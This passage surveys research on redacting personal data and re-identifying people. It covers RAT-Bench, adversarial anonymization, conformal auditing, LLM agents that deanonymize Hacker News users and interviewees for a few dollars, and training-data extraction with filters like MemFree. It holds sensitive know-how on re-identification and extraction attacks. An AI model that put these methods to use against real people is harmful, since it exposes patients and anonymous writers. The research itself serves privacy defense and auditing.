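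Patterns are also fast. Cloudera's *Content filters in Guardrails* describes a chatbot filter that uses Presidio and regular expressions without calling a language model. By comparison, the language model in Burkin's detector took 0.4 seconds for a short nursing note and 7.5 seconds for a discharge summary. That delay is acceptable when a hospital is preparing a research file, but less so when a chatbot user is waiting for a reply.

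Mistakes are also easy to trace and fix. Presidio can record how it reached each decision, and if a pattern caused a mistake, staff can correct it and test the change on old replies. Fixing a trained tagger usually takes new examples and more training, which may change its behavior on other text.

Hospitals can combine the methods. Burkin's most cautious version used patterns, a clinical tagger and a language model, and masked anything any of them flagged. It found 98.9% of the identifiers in the nursing notes, but only 54% of the items it masked were real identifiers. This trade-off is reasonable for a hospital that mainly wants to keep names and numbers out of replies.

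To protect the lighthouse keeper, the hospital could add "stiff person syndrome" to the list. The filter would then block the reply about him, but it would also block "Yes, our neurologists treat stiff person syndrome", which answers the visitor's question without exposing anyone.

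## RAT-Bench: grading redaction tools by re-identification risk

Two redaction tools can have the same recall and leave people at very different risk, because some details identify a person much better than others. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues at Imperial College London, February 2026) measures that risk directly. It ran 12 tools on the same texts, had a language model guess the personal details from what was left, and calculated how likely the correct guesses were to identify someone. Most of the tools work from lists, so the test shows how well lists perform when graded by re-identification risk.

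### How RAT-Bench makes its texts

Researchers can't publish real transcripts full of personal details, so Krčo and colleagues generated artificial ones. They started with records from a US Census Bureau survey that have no names but give nine indirect identifiers: state, gender, age, race, marital status, education, employment status, occupation and citizenship. They turned each age into a date of birth by choosing the day and month at random. They then invented six direct identifiers for each person: a name, social security number, credit card number, phone number, address and email address. The addresses belong to restaurants, so nobody's home appears in the data.

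GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, then wrote a doctor's appointment, a chatbot conversation or a meeting in which the person reveals some of these details. There are three levels of difficulty:

| Level | State of residence | Marital status |
|---|---|---|
| Standard form | "I live in the state of California" | "I am divorced" |
| Non-standard form | "I've been in cali for as long as I remember" | "I'm not married any more" |
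| Implied | Catches the BART, a San Francisco Bay Area train, to work | Says that things changed after a split with Amy |

Texts at the first two levels contain one direct identifier and five indirect ones. The implied texts contain only indirect identifiers, because people don't normally imply direct ones such as phone numbers.

Krčo and colleagues picked the benchmark's 100 people because their five indirect identifiers alone would give an attacker at least a 90% chance of naming them correctly. The results therefore describe people who are unusually easy to identify.

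After each tool redacted the texts, GPT-4.1 acted as the attacker and guessed the missing details. The team also tried newer models, but GPT-5 often refused to guess. A real attacker could use a strong model that doesn't refuse, so the test may understate the risk.

### From correct guesses to a risk

If the attacker recovers a direct identifier, RAT-Bench sets the risk to 1. Otherwise the risk depends on how many Americans share the indirect identifiers that the attacker guessed correctly. The survey alone doesn't give this number, because it covers only a small share of the population.

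To fill the gap, RAT-Bench uses a method from Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*. Their model learns from a sample how common each value is and how strongly each pair of attributes goes together. From this it estimates p, the probability that a random person has the whole combination. In a population of n people, the chance that a match is correct is

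κ = (1 − (1 − p)^n) / (np).

The formula averages the chance of a correct guess over the possible numbers of people who fit the description. It is Benitez and Malin's "total risk" divided by the number of people, except that they assumed every value was equally likely.

Rocher and colleagues tested the model on populations in which they could count the unique people. In one population of 3 million Americans, 78.7% of people had a unique combination of birth date, area, marital status and gender, and the model's estimate was 78.2%. For Governor Weld, they estimated a 58% chance that his combination of ZIP code, birth date and sex was unique, close to Barth-Jones's 62%. Because a guess can be right even when several people match, the chance that Sweeney had the right man was higher, at 77%. It would have been 99.8% if the hospital record had also shown that he had five children.

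RAT-Bench counts a person as re-identified if the risk is above 20%, which means fewer than five people share the recovered details. This is more lenient than Heritage's 5% limit, but changing the limit hardly affected how the tools ranked.

Two tools can have the same recall but leave different re-identification risks. Suppose a letter gives the lighthouse keeper's name, phone number, sex, birth date, former job and region. Tools A and B both remove the name and phone number, and both miss the job and region. Of the other two identifiers, Tool A removes only the birth date and Tool B removes only his sex. Each tool finds three of the six identifiers, so both have 50% recall.

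By the made-up figures used earlier, 150 people in New England once kept a lighthouse. If 135 of them are men, Tool A leaves a one in 135 chance of a correct guess, or 0.7%. For Tool B, suppose that the keepers' birth dates are spread evenly over 30 years, or about 10,950 days. Then

κ = (1 − (1 − 1/10,950)^150) / (150/10,950) ≈ 0.993.

Tool B leaves a 99% chance if the attacker has a list of former keepers with their birth dates. RAT-Bench always assumes that this list exists, so, like Benitez and Malin's calculation, it can overstate the risk from a stranger. It can also understate the risk from a neighbor, because diagnoses aren't among its nine indirect identifiers. A tool could leave "stiff person syndrome" in every text without getting a worse score.

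### What the tools left behind

The table gives the share of people re-identified after redaction by some of the tools. Azure is Microsoft's commercial PII service. Scrubadub and Textwash are free. The two language models followed a short prompt from Anthropic to replace personally identifying information with "XXX".

| Tool | Standard form | Non-standard form | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No redaction | 100% | 98% | 32% |
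| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Scrubadub | 37% | 89% | 29% |
| Textwash | 39% | 55% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 72% | 21% |
| Average of all 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

When the details were in standard form, the tools removed most names and numbers, and the remaining risk came mainly from indirect identifiers, which most tools rarely hid except for birth dates, states and races. Many direct identifiers also got through when they were in non-standard form. Scrubadub missed an email address containing "at g mail dot com", and GPT-4.1 missed a phone number written out in words. Krčo and colleagues found language models more robust than the other tools on such text, but GPT-4.1's rate still more than doubled.

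The tools barely helped with implied details, lowering the re-identification rate from 32% to 28% on average. The rate was low to begin with only because the attacker often failed to infer those details, and a better attacker would presumably re-identify more people.

Azure had the lowest risk on explicit details partly because it deleted so much. In one transcript it masked "two weeks" and the label "Target", which only marked who was speaking. It also removed "one" from the middle of "honestly" and "now" from the end of "know". Krčo and colleagues measured the damage with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the redacted text matches the original wording. On BLEU, GPT-4.1 offered a better compromise than Azure. But on a similar score called ROUGE, GPT-4.1 got 0.923 and Azure 0.928, so GPT-4.1's advantage depends on which score is used.

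When details were in standard form, Azure and GPT-4.1 did about as well in Spanish and Chinese as in English, but Presidio's rate rose from 48% on the comparable English texts to 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese.

Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*, built a Malaysian version and added OpenAI Privacy Filter. In Malaysian English, Privacy Filter had the lowest rate of any tool on standard-form details, at 18%. It has no category for occupation or marital status, so it probably did well by removing dates and addresses, which narrow down a person the most. This supports using lists, since a short list that covers the most identifying details can prevent much of the risk. But the rate rose to 59% for non-standard forms, and in Bahasa Malaysia it was 42% for standard forms and 83% for non-standard ones.

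Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was steadier, with average rates between 23% and 29% across both languages and two prompts. Presidio averaged 40% in Bahasa Malaysia but deleted so much that its BLEU score was 0.17. These figures aren't directly comparable with the American ones, because a different model wrote and attacked the texts.

The Malaysian results for implied details were much better. Haiku cut the rate from 35% to 1% with one of the prompts, and Presidio cut it to 2%. But the attacker had initially identified only 5% of people from these texts, so Chew and colleagues strengthened the clues in 61 of the 100 by hand. How well a tool hides implied details seems to depend heavily on how the test's writers hint at them.

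### Rewriting until a simulated attacker fails

A tool can also use a risk judgment to decide what to remove. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes adversarial anonymization, a method that uses two language models. The user supplies a text and a set of attributes to hide, such as age and location. One model acts as an attacker and tries to infer the attributes. The other rewrites the passages that revealed them, and the attacker tries again on the new version. This repeats until the attacker can't infer any of the attributes, or for a fixed number of rounds.

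In one example, someone writes online about walking over to see the "left shark" after final exams. The comment doesn't name a place, so a detector that looks for locations finds nothing. But the left shark was a dancer in the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona, and a language model can work out that the writer lived nearby. The rewriting model could then replace "left shark" with something less specific.

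Staab and colleagues tested the method on 426 Reddit profiles with GPT-4 as the final attacker. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the attributes from the original comments, 66.3% after Azure had redacted them and 41.6% after five rounds of rewriting. When GPT-4 rewrote the comments five times without the attacker's feedback, it did about 10 percentage points worse at hiding the attributes. Participants in a 50-person study also found the rewritten texts far more readable than Azure's.

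Many of the remaining correct guesses were about broad facts. After three rounds, GPT-4 guessed the writer's country correctly 46% of the time, but the city 1.3% of the time. Some guesses relied on stereotypes, such as assuming that someone who discusses lipstick is a woman. It is debatable whether a correct guess of this kind counts as a leak.

RAT-Bench tested the same method with four different lists of attributes to hide:

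| List | Standard form | Non-standard form | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own 15 identifiers | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| The same 15 and 10 others | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Five of the 15, chosen at random | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| Presidio's list | 56% | 84% | 26% |

The method beat every other tool on details in standard form when it used the benchmark's own list, but it did worse than Presidio when it used Presidio's list. The simulated attacker looks only for the attributes on its list, and the rewriting stops once the attacker can't find them. So, as with k-anonymity, a method that judges risk also needed a list, here one of the facts an attacker might want to infer.

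A long list seems to do little harm, since ten extra attributes made the results only slightly worse in one column and better in another. A hospital could therefore add diagnoses, former jobs and other attributes, but the list would still include only what its staff had thought of.

The 2% figure is also optimistic because GPT-4.1 was the attacker in both the rewriting and the final test. Staab and colleagues acknowledge that a text that defeats one attacker may not defeat one that is stronger or has more background knowledge.

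### A guarantee for a specified attacker

A result against one simulated attacker is easier to interpret if the auditor can say how far it applies to new documents. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical guarantee for this. The auditor first specifies an attacker, including its software, background information and list of candidates. For each document, the attacker assigns every candidate a probability of being the person described.

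The auditor then runs the attack on, say, 100 documents about known people. The score for each document is the total probability the attacker gives to the real person and everyone ranked above them. If the document is about Beth, and the attacker gives Ann 50%, Beth 30% and Carol 15%, the score is 0.8.

For 95% confidence, the auditor uses the 96th lowest score as a cutoff. The auditor then scores each candidate for a new document in the same way and shortlists those at or below the cutoff. If the new document is like the other 100, its true score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places among them. The chance that the real person is on the shortlist is therefore at least 96/101, or 95%. Huang and colleagues suggest that an organization withhold or further redact documents with few candidates on their shortlists.

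A long shortlist is less reassuring than a large group under k-anonymity, because the attacker may strongly favor one name on it. In a test on descriptions of fictional characters, the median shortlist had about 170 names, but the attacker's top guess was right half the time. The shortlist's length also depends on the confidence level. For one set of redacted court records, the median shortlist had 19 names at 99% confidence, four at 95% and one at 90%. A rule requiring at least five names would pass a typical record at 99% and block it at 95%, although the attacker knew the same things in both cases.

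The guarantee also holds only for the specified attacker. For a less redacted version of the court records, an attacker with basic information about each case got a median shortlist of all 1,268 candidates. With keywords from each case, the same attacker got a shortlist of one. If the attacker changes after the auditor sets the cutoff, the guarantee may fail. In a test on blog posts, the shortlist included the real author only 83.5% of the time, not the promised 95%, after the number of known posts per author fell from ten to one. Huang and colleagues recommend testing several attackers and recalculating the cutoff after any change, but they acknowledge that this does not protect against unanticipated attacks.

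### Using these tests on live replies

All these tests grade finished texts, whereas a chatbot's filter has to judge each reply while the visitor waits. A single reply usually contains fewer identifiers than a RAT-Bench transcript, but a long conversation may reveal as much. A hospital that tests its assistant this way should therefore give the simulated attacker the whole conversation. The results for non-standard forms are the better guide to how a filter would perform against a determined visitor, who can ask for details in an unusual format.

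Adversarial anonymization is more practical before launch than during a conversation because five rounds take ten calls to a language model. Huang and colleagues' guarantee is harder to transfer because it holds only if new documents resemble the ones used to set the cutoff, and visitors choose their questions and can change them when the filter blocks a reply.

A filter could instead estimate how many people match the details in a reply. *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for k-anonymity Estimation* (2025) introduced BRANCH, a method that does this for free text. For a pregnant nurse in Austin, a language model would estimate the city's population, the share of residents who are nurses and the share of those nurses who are pregnant. With made-up figures, 1,000,000 × 1% × 2% gives 200 people.

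*Beyond Direct Identifiers* (Li, Yu and Hirschberg, 2026) applies a simpler version to questions people send to chatbots. A small model on the user's side rewrites each question before it goes to a larger remote model. The team tuned the small model's instructions to produce good answers and large estimated groups. The share of PII that leaked fell from 29% to 11% with one small model but rose from 35% to 67% with another. The tuning didn't directly penalize leaked PII, and the estimated group sizes hardly changed.

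Li and colleagues warn that nobody has calibrated the estimates against real population statistics. When the estimator lacks the information it needs, it defaults to a population of 400 million, which makes the text look safe. That could easily happen with a detail as rare as the lighthouse keeper's job. A hospital would do better to assume a group of one, the cautious default in HHS's example.

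## What language models infer from redacted hospital notes and online profiles

RAT-Bench used artificial transcripts, so it doesn't show how much a language model can work out from real text. In 2026, researchers tested this on redacted hospital notes, online accounts and anonymized interviews. Some also gave the model a web search tool so it could look for a name as well as guess attributes.

### Two paths from a redacted note to a patient

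Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, studied 222,949 notes about 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York City. They redacted the notes with the dictionary tool Philter, then trained BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters (small by current standards), on notes from 80% of the patients and tested it on notes from another 10%. The model predicted six attributes: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient's area was richer or poorer than the median, and the year and month of the note.

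The team imagines a note about a pregnant patient who loves dressage, or competitive horse riding. A redaction tool would remove her birth date and ZIP code. But the pregnancy shows that she is a woman of childbearing age, and an expensive hobby suggests that she lives in a wealthy area. Even if the tool makes no mistakes, both the medical content and the other personal details can still help identify her. Where people live and what they earn affect which illnesses they get and what they tell their doctors, so a model trained on enough notes can use a patient's illnesses and statements to infer where she lives and what she earns.

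To see how much each path reveals, the team had the model predict the patient's borough from different versions of the notes:

| What the model read | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guess) | 50.0% |
| Diagnosis only | 58.6% |
| Redacted note | 78.4% |
| Full note with identifiers | 82.8% |

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a model ranks people. The AUC for Brooklyn is the chance that the model assigns a random patient from Brooklyn a higher probability of living there than a random patient from elsewhere. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The figures in the table are weighted averages of the AUCs for the five boroughs and a category for everywhere else.

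Redaction lowered the AUC by only 4.4 points, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the risk comes from content that hospitals consider safe to share. The diagnosis result supports this, although 58.6% is not far above chance. The 78.4% result is weaker evidence against the Safe Harbor list itself, because Philter misses identifiers. It found only 68% of the names in the Boston nursing notes, so some of the New York notes probably still contained a street or a clinic. The model could also have learned to recognize the hospital instead of anything about the patient, if notes differ in style across NYU Langone's three locations.

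The model identified the patient's sex with more than 99.7% accuracy, but Safe Harbor lets hospitals keep a patient's sex, and most notes use "he" or "she". More surprisingly, the model beat chance on all six attributes, even the month of the note, after training on only 1,000 examples.

### From six guesses to one patient

The team then simulated an attacker who uses these predictions to find the patient. The attacker looks up everyone in a patient database who matches the predicted attributes and picks one of them at random. The chance of success is

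P(re-identification) = P(the patient is in the group) × 1 / (size of the group).

A single wrong prediction puts the patient outside the group. The attacker can guard against this by accepting the model's two best guesses for the borough instead of one, but that also makes the group larger. Suppose that using one borough gives a group of 40 people with a 10% chance of containing the patient. The attacker's chance of picking the patient from the group at random is then 10% ÷ 40, or 0.25%. If using two boroughs gives a group of 90 with a 15% chance of containing the patient, the attacker's chance falls to about 0.17%.

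With two possible values for sex, six for borough, ten for year, twelve for month, two for income and two for insurance, there are 5,760 ways to set these limits. The team tried them all, and the best one re-identified 0.34% of patients. An attacker who always guessed the most common values re-identified at most 0.0091%, so the model made re-identification about 37 times as likely.

The 0.34% figure is the highest of thousands of results, and a real attacker would have to choose a setting without knowing the correct answers. The attacker would also need identified notes to train the model and a database that lists every candidate's insurance and the dates of their notes. Voter lists don't include insurance or note dates, and few people outside a hospital have both the identified notes and such a database.

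The 0.34% rate also depends on how many people are in the database. The attack covered about 17,000 test patients. A random guess among that many people would be right 0.006% of the time, close to the 0.0091% baseline, so the database probably contained only those patients. If it had contained all 170,283, each group would have been about ten times as large and the best result about 0.03%. The team's largest estimate, that over 800,000 urban Americans would be exposed, is therefore unconvincing. It applies the 0.34% rate to 278 million people, but an attacker searching among that many would face far larger groups.

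In other ways the test understates the danger. The simulated attacker uses only the six predictions made from the note, then picks at random from the group. A real attacker could read about the patient's operation, job and children, then check social media to see who fits. Someone who already knows the patient, such as an ex-husband, might be able to identify her from the date of the operation alone.

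### Whether 0.34% is "very small"

HHS sets no number for a "very small" risk. The New York figure of 0.34% is far below Heritage's 5% limit but about 26 times the 0.013% from the Kwok and Lafky test. Jiang and colleagues point out that in MIMIC-IV, a set of hospital records widely used in research, 0.34% would be about 170 patients.

However, the attacker would not know which 170, since every guess would look equally plausible, and more than 99% of the guesses would be wrong. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), does not count an educated guess as a disclosure, even if it happens to be right. According to its guidance, *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the guesser needs some certainty that the information is about one person and not another. This attack therefore identifies hardly anyone by the ICO's standard.

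An expert could therefore reasonably call 0.34% very small for the average patient, but the study gives no figure for the patients who are easiest to find. The formula would group the lighthouse keeper with other men who have the same kind of insurance, even if his note mentioned the lighthouse.

### What a searching agent finds for a few dollars

An AI agent with web search can follow up a detail like the lighthouse. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested such agents on users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. To be able to check the results without exposing anyone, they chose 338 users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarized each user's posts and removed names, links and usernames. The agent then searched the web for the person described. It named 226 users (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly,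 so 90% of the names it gave were right. For nearly all the rest, it gave no name. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

People who link to their LinkedIn pages are not trying to hide, so the agent would probably identify fewer users who want to stay anonymous. The team also tested the agent on real interviews in which scientists told Anthropic how they use AI. Anthropic had redacted the transcripts before publishing them. The agent proposed names for 11 of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research, and the team judged nine of those names to be right, though confirming them would require asking the scientists.

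Lermen and colleagues also built a method for matching large collections of profiles. When they set it so that 99% of its matches were correct, it linked 45.1% of 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. An older statistical method, adapted from a well-known attack on Netflix ratings, linked 0.1%. A larger pool of accounts gave surprisingly little protection. When 90% of its matches had to be correct, the new method found 68% of the true matches among 1,000 accounts and 55% among 89,000.

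The amount of text mattered more. The team took Reddit users who discussed films, split each user's posts into two profiles, and tried to match them. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of the users whose two profiles had one film in common, but 48.1% of those with ten or more.

These tests mostly assume that there is a match to find. If many people have no matching profile, more of the attacker's answers will be wrong:

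precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have a matching profile. Among those people, T is the share the attacker matches correctly and W is the share matched to the wrong profile. F is the share of people without a profile for whom the attacker still gives an answer. If T is 50%, W is 2% and F is 1%, then 96% of the attacker's answers are right when everyone has a profile, but only 33% are right when one person in 100 has one.

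An attacker can make fewer wrong matches by answering only when very confident. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their attack could still find 9% of the people with a match at 90% precision, even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. This estimate is shaky because it requires the attack to give a wrong answer for no more than about one in a million people without a match, and the team tested only 5,000 such people.

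The results on cost are more solid, and they weaken Barth-Jones's argument that a snoop would find a private detective cheaper. A skilled investigator could find the same clues as these agents but would charge more than $4. In El Emam's formula for overall risk, a lower price raises both the probability of an attempt and its chance of success. Agents also bring a stranger's ability to identify the lighthouse keeper closer to a neighbor's, because they can search old local newspapers in minutes, if the newspapers are online, instead of the evening it would take the stranger.

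### AgentDoxx: interviews with known answers

Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, set out to measure such attacks on interviews where they knew who was speaking. They chose 822 real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum for public question-and-answer sessions and linked to pages about themselves. A language model used those pages to write an invented interview with each person about using AI at work. The interviews described employers and publications without naming them, and reviewers removed any remaining direct identifiers. Thirty evaluators who read a mix of real and invented interviews could not tell which were which.

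The researchers then had 15 combinations of model and settings try to identify each speaker. The five best combinations named 47% to 48% of the speakers and averaged 41 to 258 seconds per interview. Three models that anyone can download named 15% to 28% without web search, from what they had memorized in training. When a model searched and the right name appeared in its results, it picked that name 91% of the time. Most failures therefore came from not finding the person's page, which better search could fix.

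Unlike the New York attacker, these models could often distinguish their correct guesses from their wrong ones. An attacker could therefore get mostly correct names by keeping only those the models marked as high or very high confidence. For six of the strongest combinations with search, 89% to 97% of those names were correct, compared with 18% to 45% of all suggested names.

On average, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors, the highest share of any group, and 6% of the actors, the lowest. A professor's employer, research area and publications are all listed online and point to one person, but actors share their credits with large casts.

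All 822 people had publicized themselves, so the results don't apply to a typical patient. Wen and Li also tried to identify the interviewees in all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews and found consistent matches for only 43, or 3.4%. A patient with no online presence is safer still, but a lighthouse keeper whom local historians have written about may face a risk closer to that of the professors.

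### What protection costs in usefulness

To compare defenses, Wen and Li selected 143 interviews that at least one model had solved and edited them in several ways. Twelve combinations of model and settings then tried again:

| Defense | Average success | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 0% |
| Mask names and places with Presidio | 62.0% | 0.42% |
| Mask with Presidio, then paraphrase | 45.9% | 1.50% |
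| Remove phrases like those that helped earlier attacks | 35.1% | 2.64% |
| Replace personal details with false ones | 34.2% | 0.85% |
| Tell the attacking model not to identify anyone | 21.6% | 0% |

After Presidio masked the interviews, at least one attacker could still name 85.3% of the speakers. Reviewers had already removed the direct identifiers, so Presidio had little left to find. The attackers identified people from ordinary wording, such as a job combined with a project and the years it took.

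Telling the model not to identify anyone worked best on average, but an attacker who runs a downloaded model can leave that instruction out. The instruction also concealed less information than it seemed to. When a model withheld the name, the name had already appeared in its search results in 37% of cases, and the model still described the person in detail in 58%.

In May 2026, Li, Wen and Li proposed a more thorough defense called AURA in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*. It starts with a list of eight attributes, such as age, location and occupation. A model with web search reads the interview and adds anything else that might identify the speaker. Other models then mask the risky phrases, write several sets of vaguer replacements and choose the version that reveals the least. AURA resembles adversarial anonymization, but it writes a new list for every text and leaves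 the unmasked wording unchanged.

The team tested AURA on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews that an agent had already linked to a person or a small group. Three different models with web search then attacked the edited versions:

| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Usefulness kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| Adversarial anonymization | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA with the eight attributes only | 3–14 | 72.7–74.7% |
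| AURA with attributes added for each speaker | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Differentially private rewriting, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |
| Differentially private rewriting, loosest setting | 4–10 | 59.3% |

Usefulness here means the share of fact pairs that a reader could still recover. Each pair combines a fact about who the speaker is with a fact about what they do, for example that a health researcher gives AI only tasks that are quick to check. The version of AURA that kept the most information preserved 97.5% of the facts about behavior but only 75.0% of those about the speaker. That loss might be acceptable in a study of how people use AI, but it would ruin a study of whether nurses get a disease more often than teachers.

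The differentially private method changes words at random to give a mathematical guarantee of privacy. At its strictest setting, it protected everyone, but only because the changes made the text useless.

AURA offers no such guarantee, and 53 interviews is a small sample. Li and colleagues calculate that even a result of zero in that sample is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.7%. Human judges also found that about 13% of AURA's rewritten passages contained something false. A hospital couldn't accept that error rate in medical records that doctors or researchers rely on.

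### How lists and risk judgments age

Masking that protects people today may fail as models improve. In the 143 AgentDoxx interviews masked by Presidio, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) identified 27% of the speakers, and GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) identified 79%. Part of this gap reflects model size rather than progress, because GPT-4.1 Mini was small even for its time.

An attacker's background knowledge can matter more than the model. In *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) had a small language model fill in the masked details in 127 European court judgments. With general documents about the cases, it restored 14.5% of the details exactly, and a version trained to reason step by step restored 15.3%. When the attacker could also search the original judgments, the figures rose to 48.7% and 57.2%. Few attackers have the originals, but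 the comparison shows how publishing a related document can make a redacted text riskier even if AI doesn't change.

These findings don't affect whether a file meets the Safe Harbor list. A hospital that removed the 18 types of identifier from its notes in 2005 doesn't have to check them again, even after the New York study. This makes the list cheap to follow and predictable. But because the list improves only when regulators amend it, a hospital can remain in compliance for decades while its patients become easier to identify.

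A risk judgment has to change when the attacker's abilities or A, the auxiliary information, change, because both are part of the estimate. That is why some HIPAA experts put an end date on their certificates. But an expert who finds in 2028 that a file has become unsafe can't recall the copies downloaded in 2026. For a public release, the expert would need to estimate the risk from every attacker who might ever read the file, which nobody can do. This is a good reason to keep detailed patient notes in a research environment, where the hospital can withdraw access. Jiang and colleagues likewise recommend stricter access controls for riskier data.

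The UK requires organizations to keep their judgments about identification risk up to date. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) adopted its anonymisation guidance on March 28, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office adopted guidance on anonymisation techniques for data protection*. The guidance requires organizations to apply a *motivated intruder test* by considering whether a determined and reasonably competent person could identify someone in the data. This intruder can search the internet, libraries and public records and question people who know that individual, and the ICO lists generative AI chatbots among the intruder's likely tools. Its examples of intruders include journalists, estranged partners, stalkers and researchers.

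Under the test, an organization must consider the methods someone is reasonably likely to use, not every theoretical attack, and cheaper methods count for more. A search that costs $4 is much harder to dismiss than one that takes a detective a week. Organizations must also keep their decisions under review as technology changes. In one of the ICO's examples, a public authority releases statistics about a program for three years but refuses in the fourth, because the program has shrunk and press coverage has made its participants easier to recognize. The guidance leaves a lot to judgment, since it requires only that the risk be "sufficiently remote" and sets no number. The ICO is reviewing the guidance because of a data law that Parliament passed in June 2025.

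A hospital could run a motivated intruder test on its website assistant by having an agent try to identify the patients in a sample of 100 conversations. At Lermen's prices, this would cost $100 to $400. The hospital could repeat the test whenever a stronger model appears and tighten the assistant's filter if the agent starts naming patients.

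## Exact-match filters against memorized training text

Redacting a hospital note doesn't protect the patient if a language model trained on the original can repeat it. A developer who has the training text can use all of it as a rule list and block any reply that matches a passage in it.

### Why models memorize

Training adjusts a model's weights to make it more likely to predict each token of a text correctly. Each further copy of a passage changes the weights in the same direction, so models memorize repeated passages best. Medical notes are very repetitive because doctors often copy text from one visit's note into the next.

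Larger models also memorize more. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia research models on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron that were in their training data. In a single try, the model with 1 billion parameters reproduced 0.8% of the emails, the one with 2.8 billion 1.3%, and the one with 12 billion 3.1%.

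A model can finish a common phrase from its general knowledge of English, but it can predict a rare string, such as a particular phone number, only if it has memorized it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some of those passages appeared in only one training document, as a patient's case history might well do.

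### How researchers measure extraction

Researchers usually test for memorization by giving the model the first part of a training passage, often 50 tokens, and checking whether it continues with the next 50 exactly. Most tests use "greedy" generation, in which the model always picks the most likely token, so it gives the same answer every time. But chatbots usually choose at random among the likely tokens, so a user who asks again may get a different answer.

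Hayes and colleagues give an example in which the greedy test failed. The largest Pythia model copied 36 tokens of a passage correctly, but the correct 37th token was only its second choice, and the rest of its output diverged from the passage. When the model sampled tokens at random, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage.

If one attempt yields a passage with probability p, then n independent attempts yield it at least once with probability

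1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt independently gets the passage with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.001, a visitor who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting the passage, and about 2,300 attempts raise the chance to 90%. A hospital that stopped each visitor after 100 attempts would reduce the chance to 9.5%, but a visitor with ten accounts could still make 1,000 attempts and have a 63% chance.

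With enough attempts, the share of Enron emails that an attacker could extract rose from 1.3% to 9.0% for the 2.8-billion-parameter model and from 3.1% to 16.1% for the largest. The greedy test can also overstate the danger. With fewer than about 17 attempts, the share of emails with at least an even chance of leaking from the 2.8-billion-parameter model is below the greedy figure. Developers can use this measure to judge risk by setting limits on the number of attempts (n) and the chance of a leak (p). Hayes and colleagues don't recommend particular values, because a leak that is tolerable for a stock phrase may not be for a phone number.

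A test also needs comparison text that the model was not trained on. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that capable models will copy almost anything already in the prompt, so a high success rate on training text alone proves little. Hayes and colleagues made the comparison with emails from outside the training data. Even with a very large number of attempts, fewer than 1% of these emails had a 10% chance of being reproduced, compared with over 5% of the Enron emails.

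### A filter built from the training text

GitHub Copilot, which suggests computer code, has such a filter. In June 2022 GitHub introduced an option to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022). Copilot now compares each suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code with an index of all public repositories on the site. GitHub refreshes the index every few months and says that fewer than 1% of suggestions typically match. Users can have Copilot discard matching suggestions or show them with a link to the original.

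GitHub hasn't published exactly how the filter works, so Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built their own, called MemFree, in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*. A program first records runs of ten consecutive tokens from the training text in a *Bloom filter*, a compact index that can check for an entry without storing its text. A Bloom filter never misses a run it has recorded, but it occasionally reports a match for one it hasn't. Whenever the model picks a token, MemFree looks up the last ten tokens, including the new one. If they match, MemFree rules out the new token and the model takes its next choice, which MemFree also checks.

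Suppose that each word is one token and that a case report in the training text contains "a retired lighthouse keeper from New England went years without a diagnosis." The model can copy the first nine words, but MemFree blocks "without" because it would complete a ten-word match. If the model chooses "before" instead, it might write "a retired lighthouse keeper from New England went years before anyone diagnosed him." MemFree allows this sentence, but a neighbor could still recognize the keeper.

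In the experiments, MemFree indexed only runs that occurred at least ten times, since models are most likely to memorize repeated text. This kept the index to 1.6 gigabytes for about 800 gigabytes of training text, but a case history that appeared once could pass through word for word. An index of every run would have taken 40.5 gigabytes, which a hospital could easily store.

### Near-copies

Ippolito and colleagues tested MemFree on four GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They gave each model 50 tokens from a training passage and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the original. Larger models came closer to the original without the filter, but with it the average BLEU similarity stayed around 0.6 at every model size. The filter made the biggest difference for passages that occurred many times in the training text.

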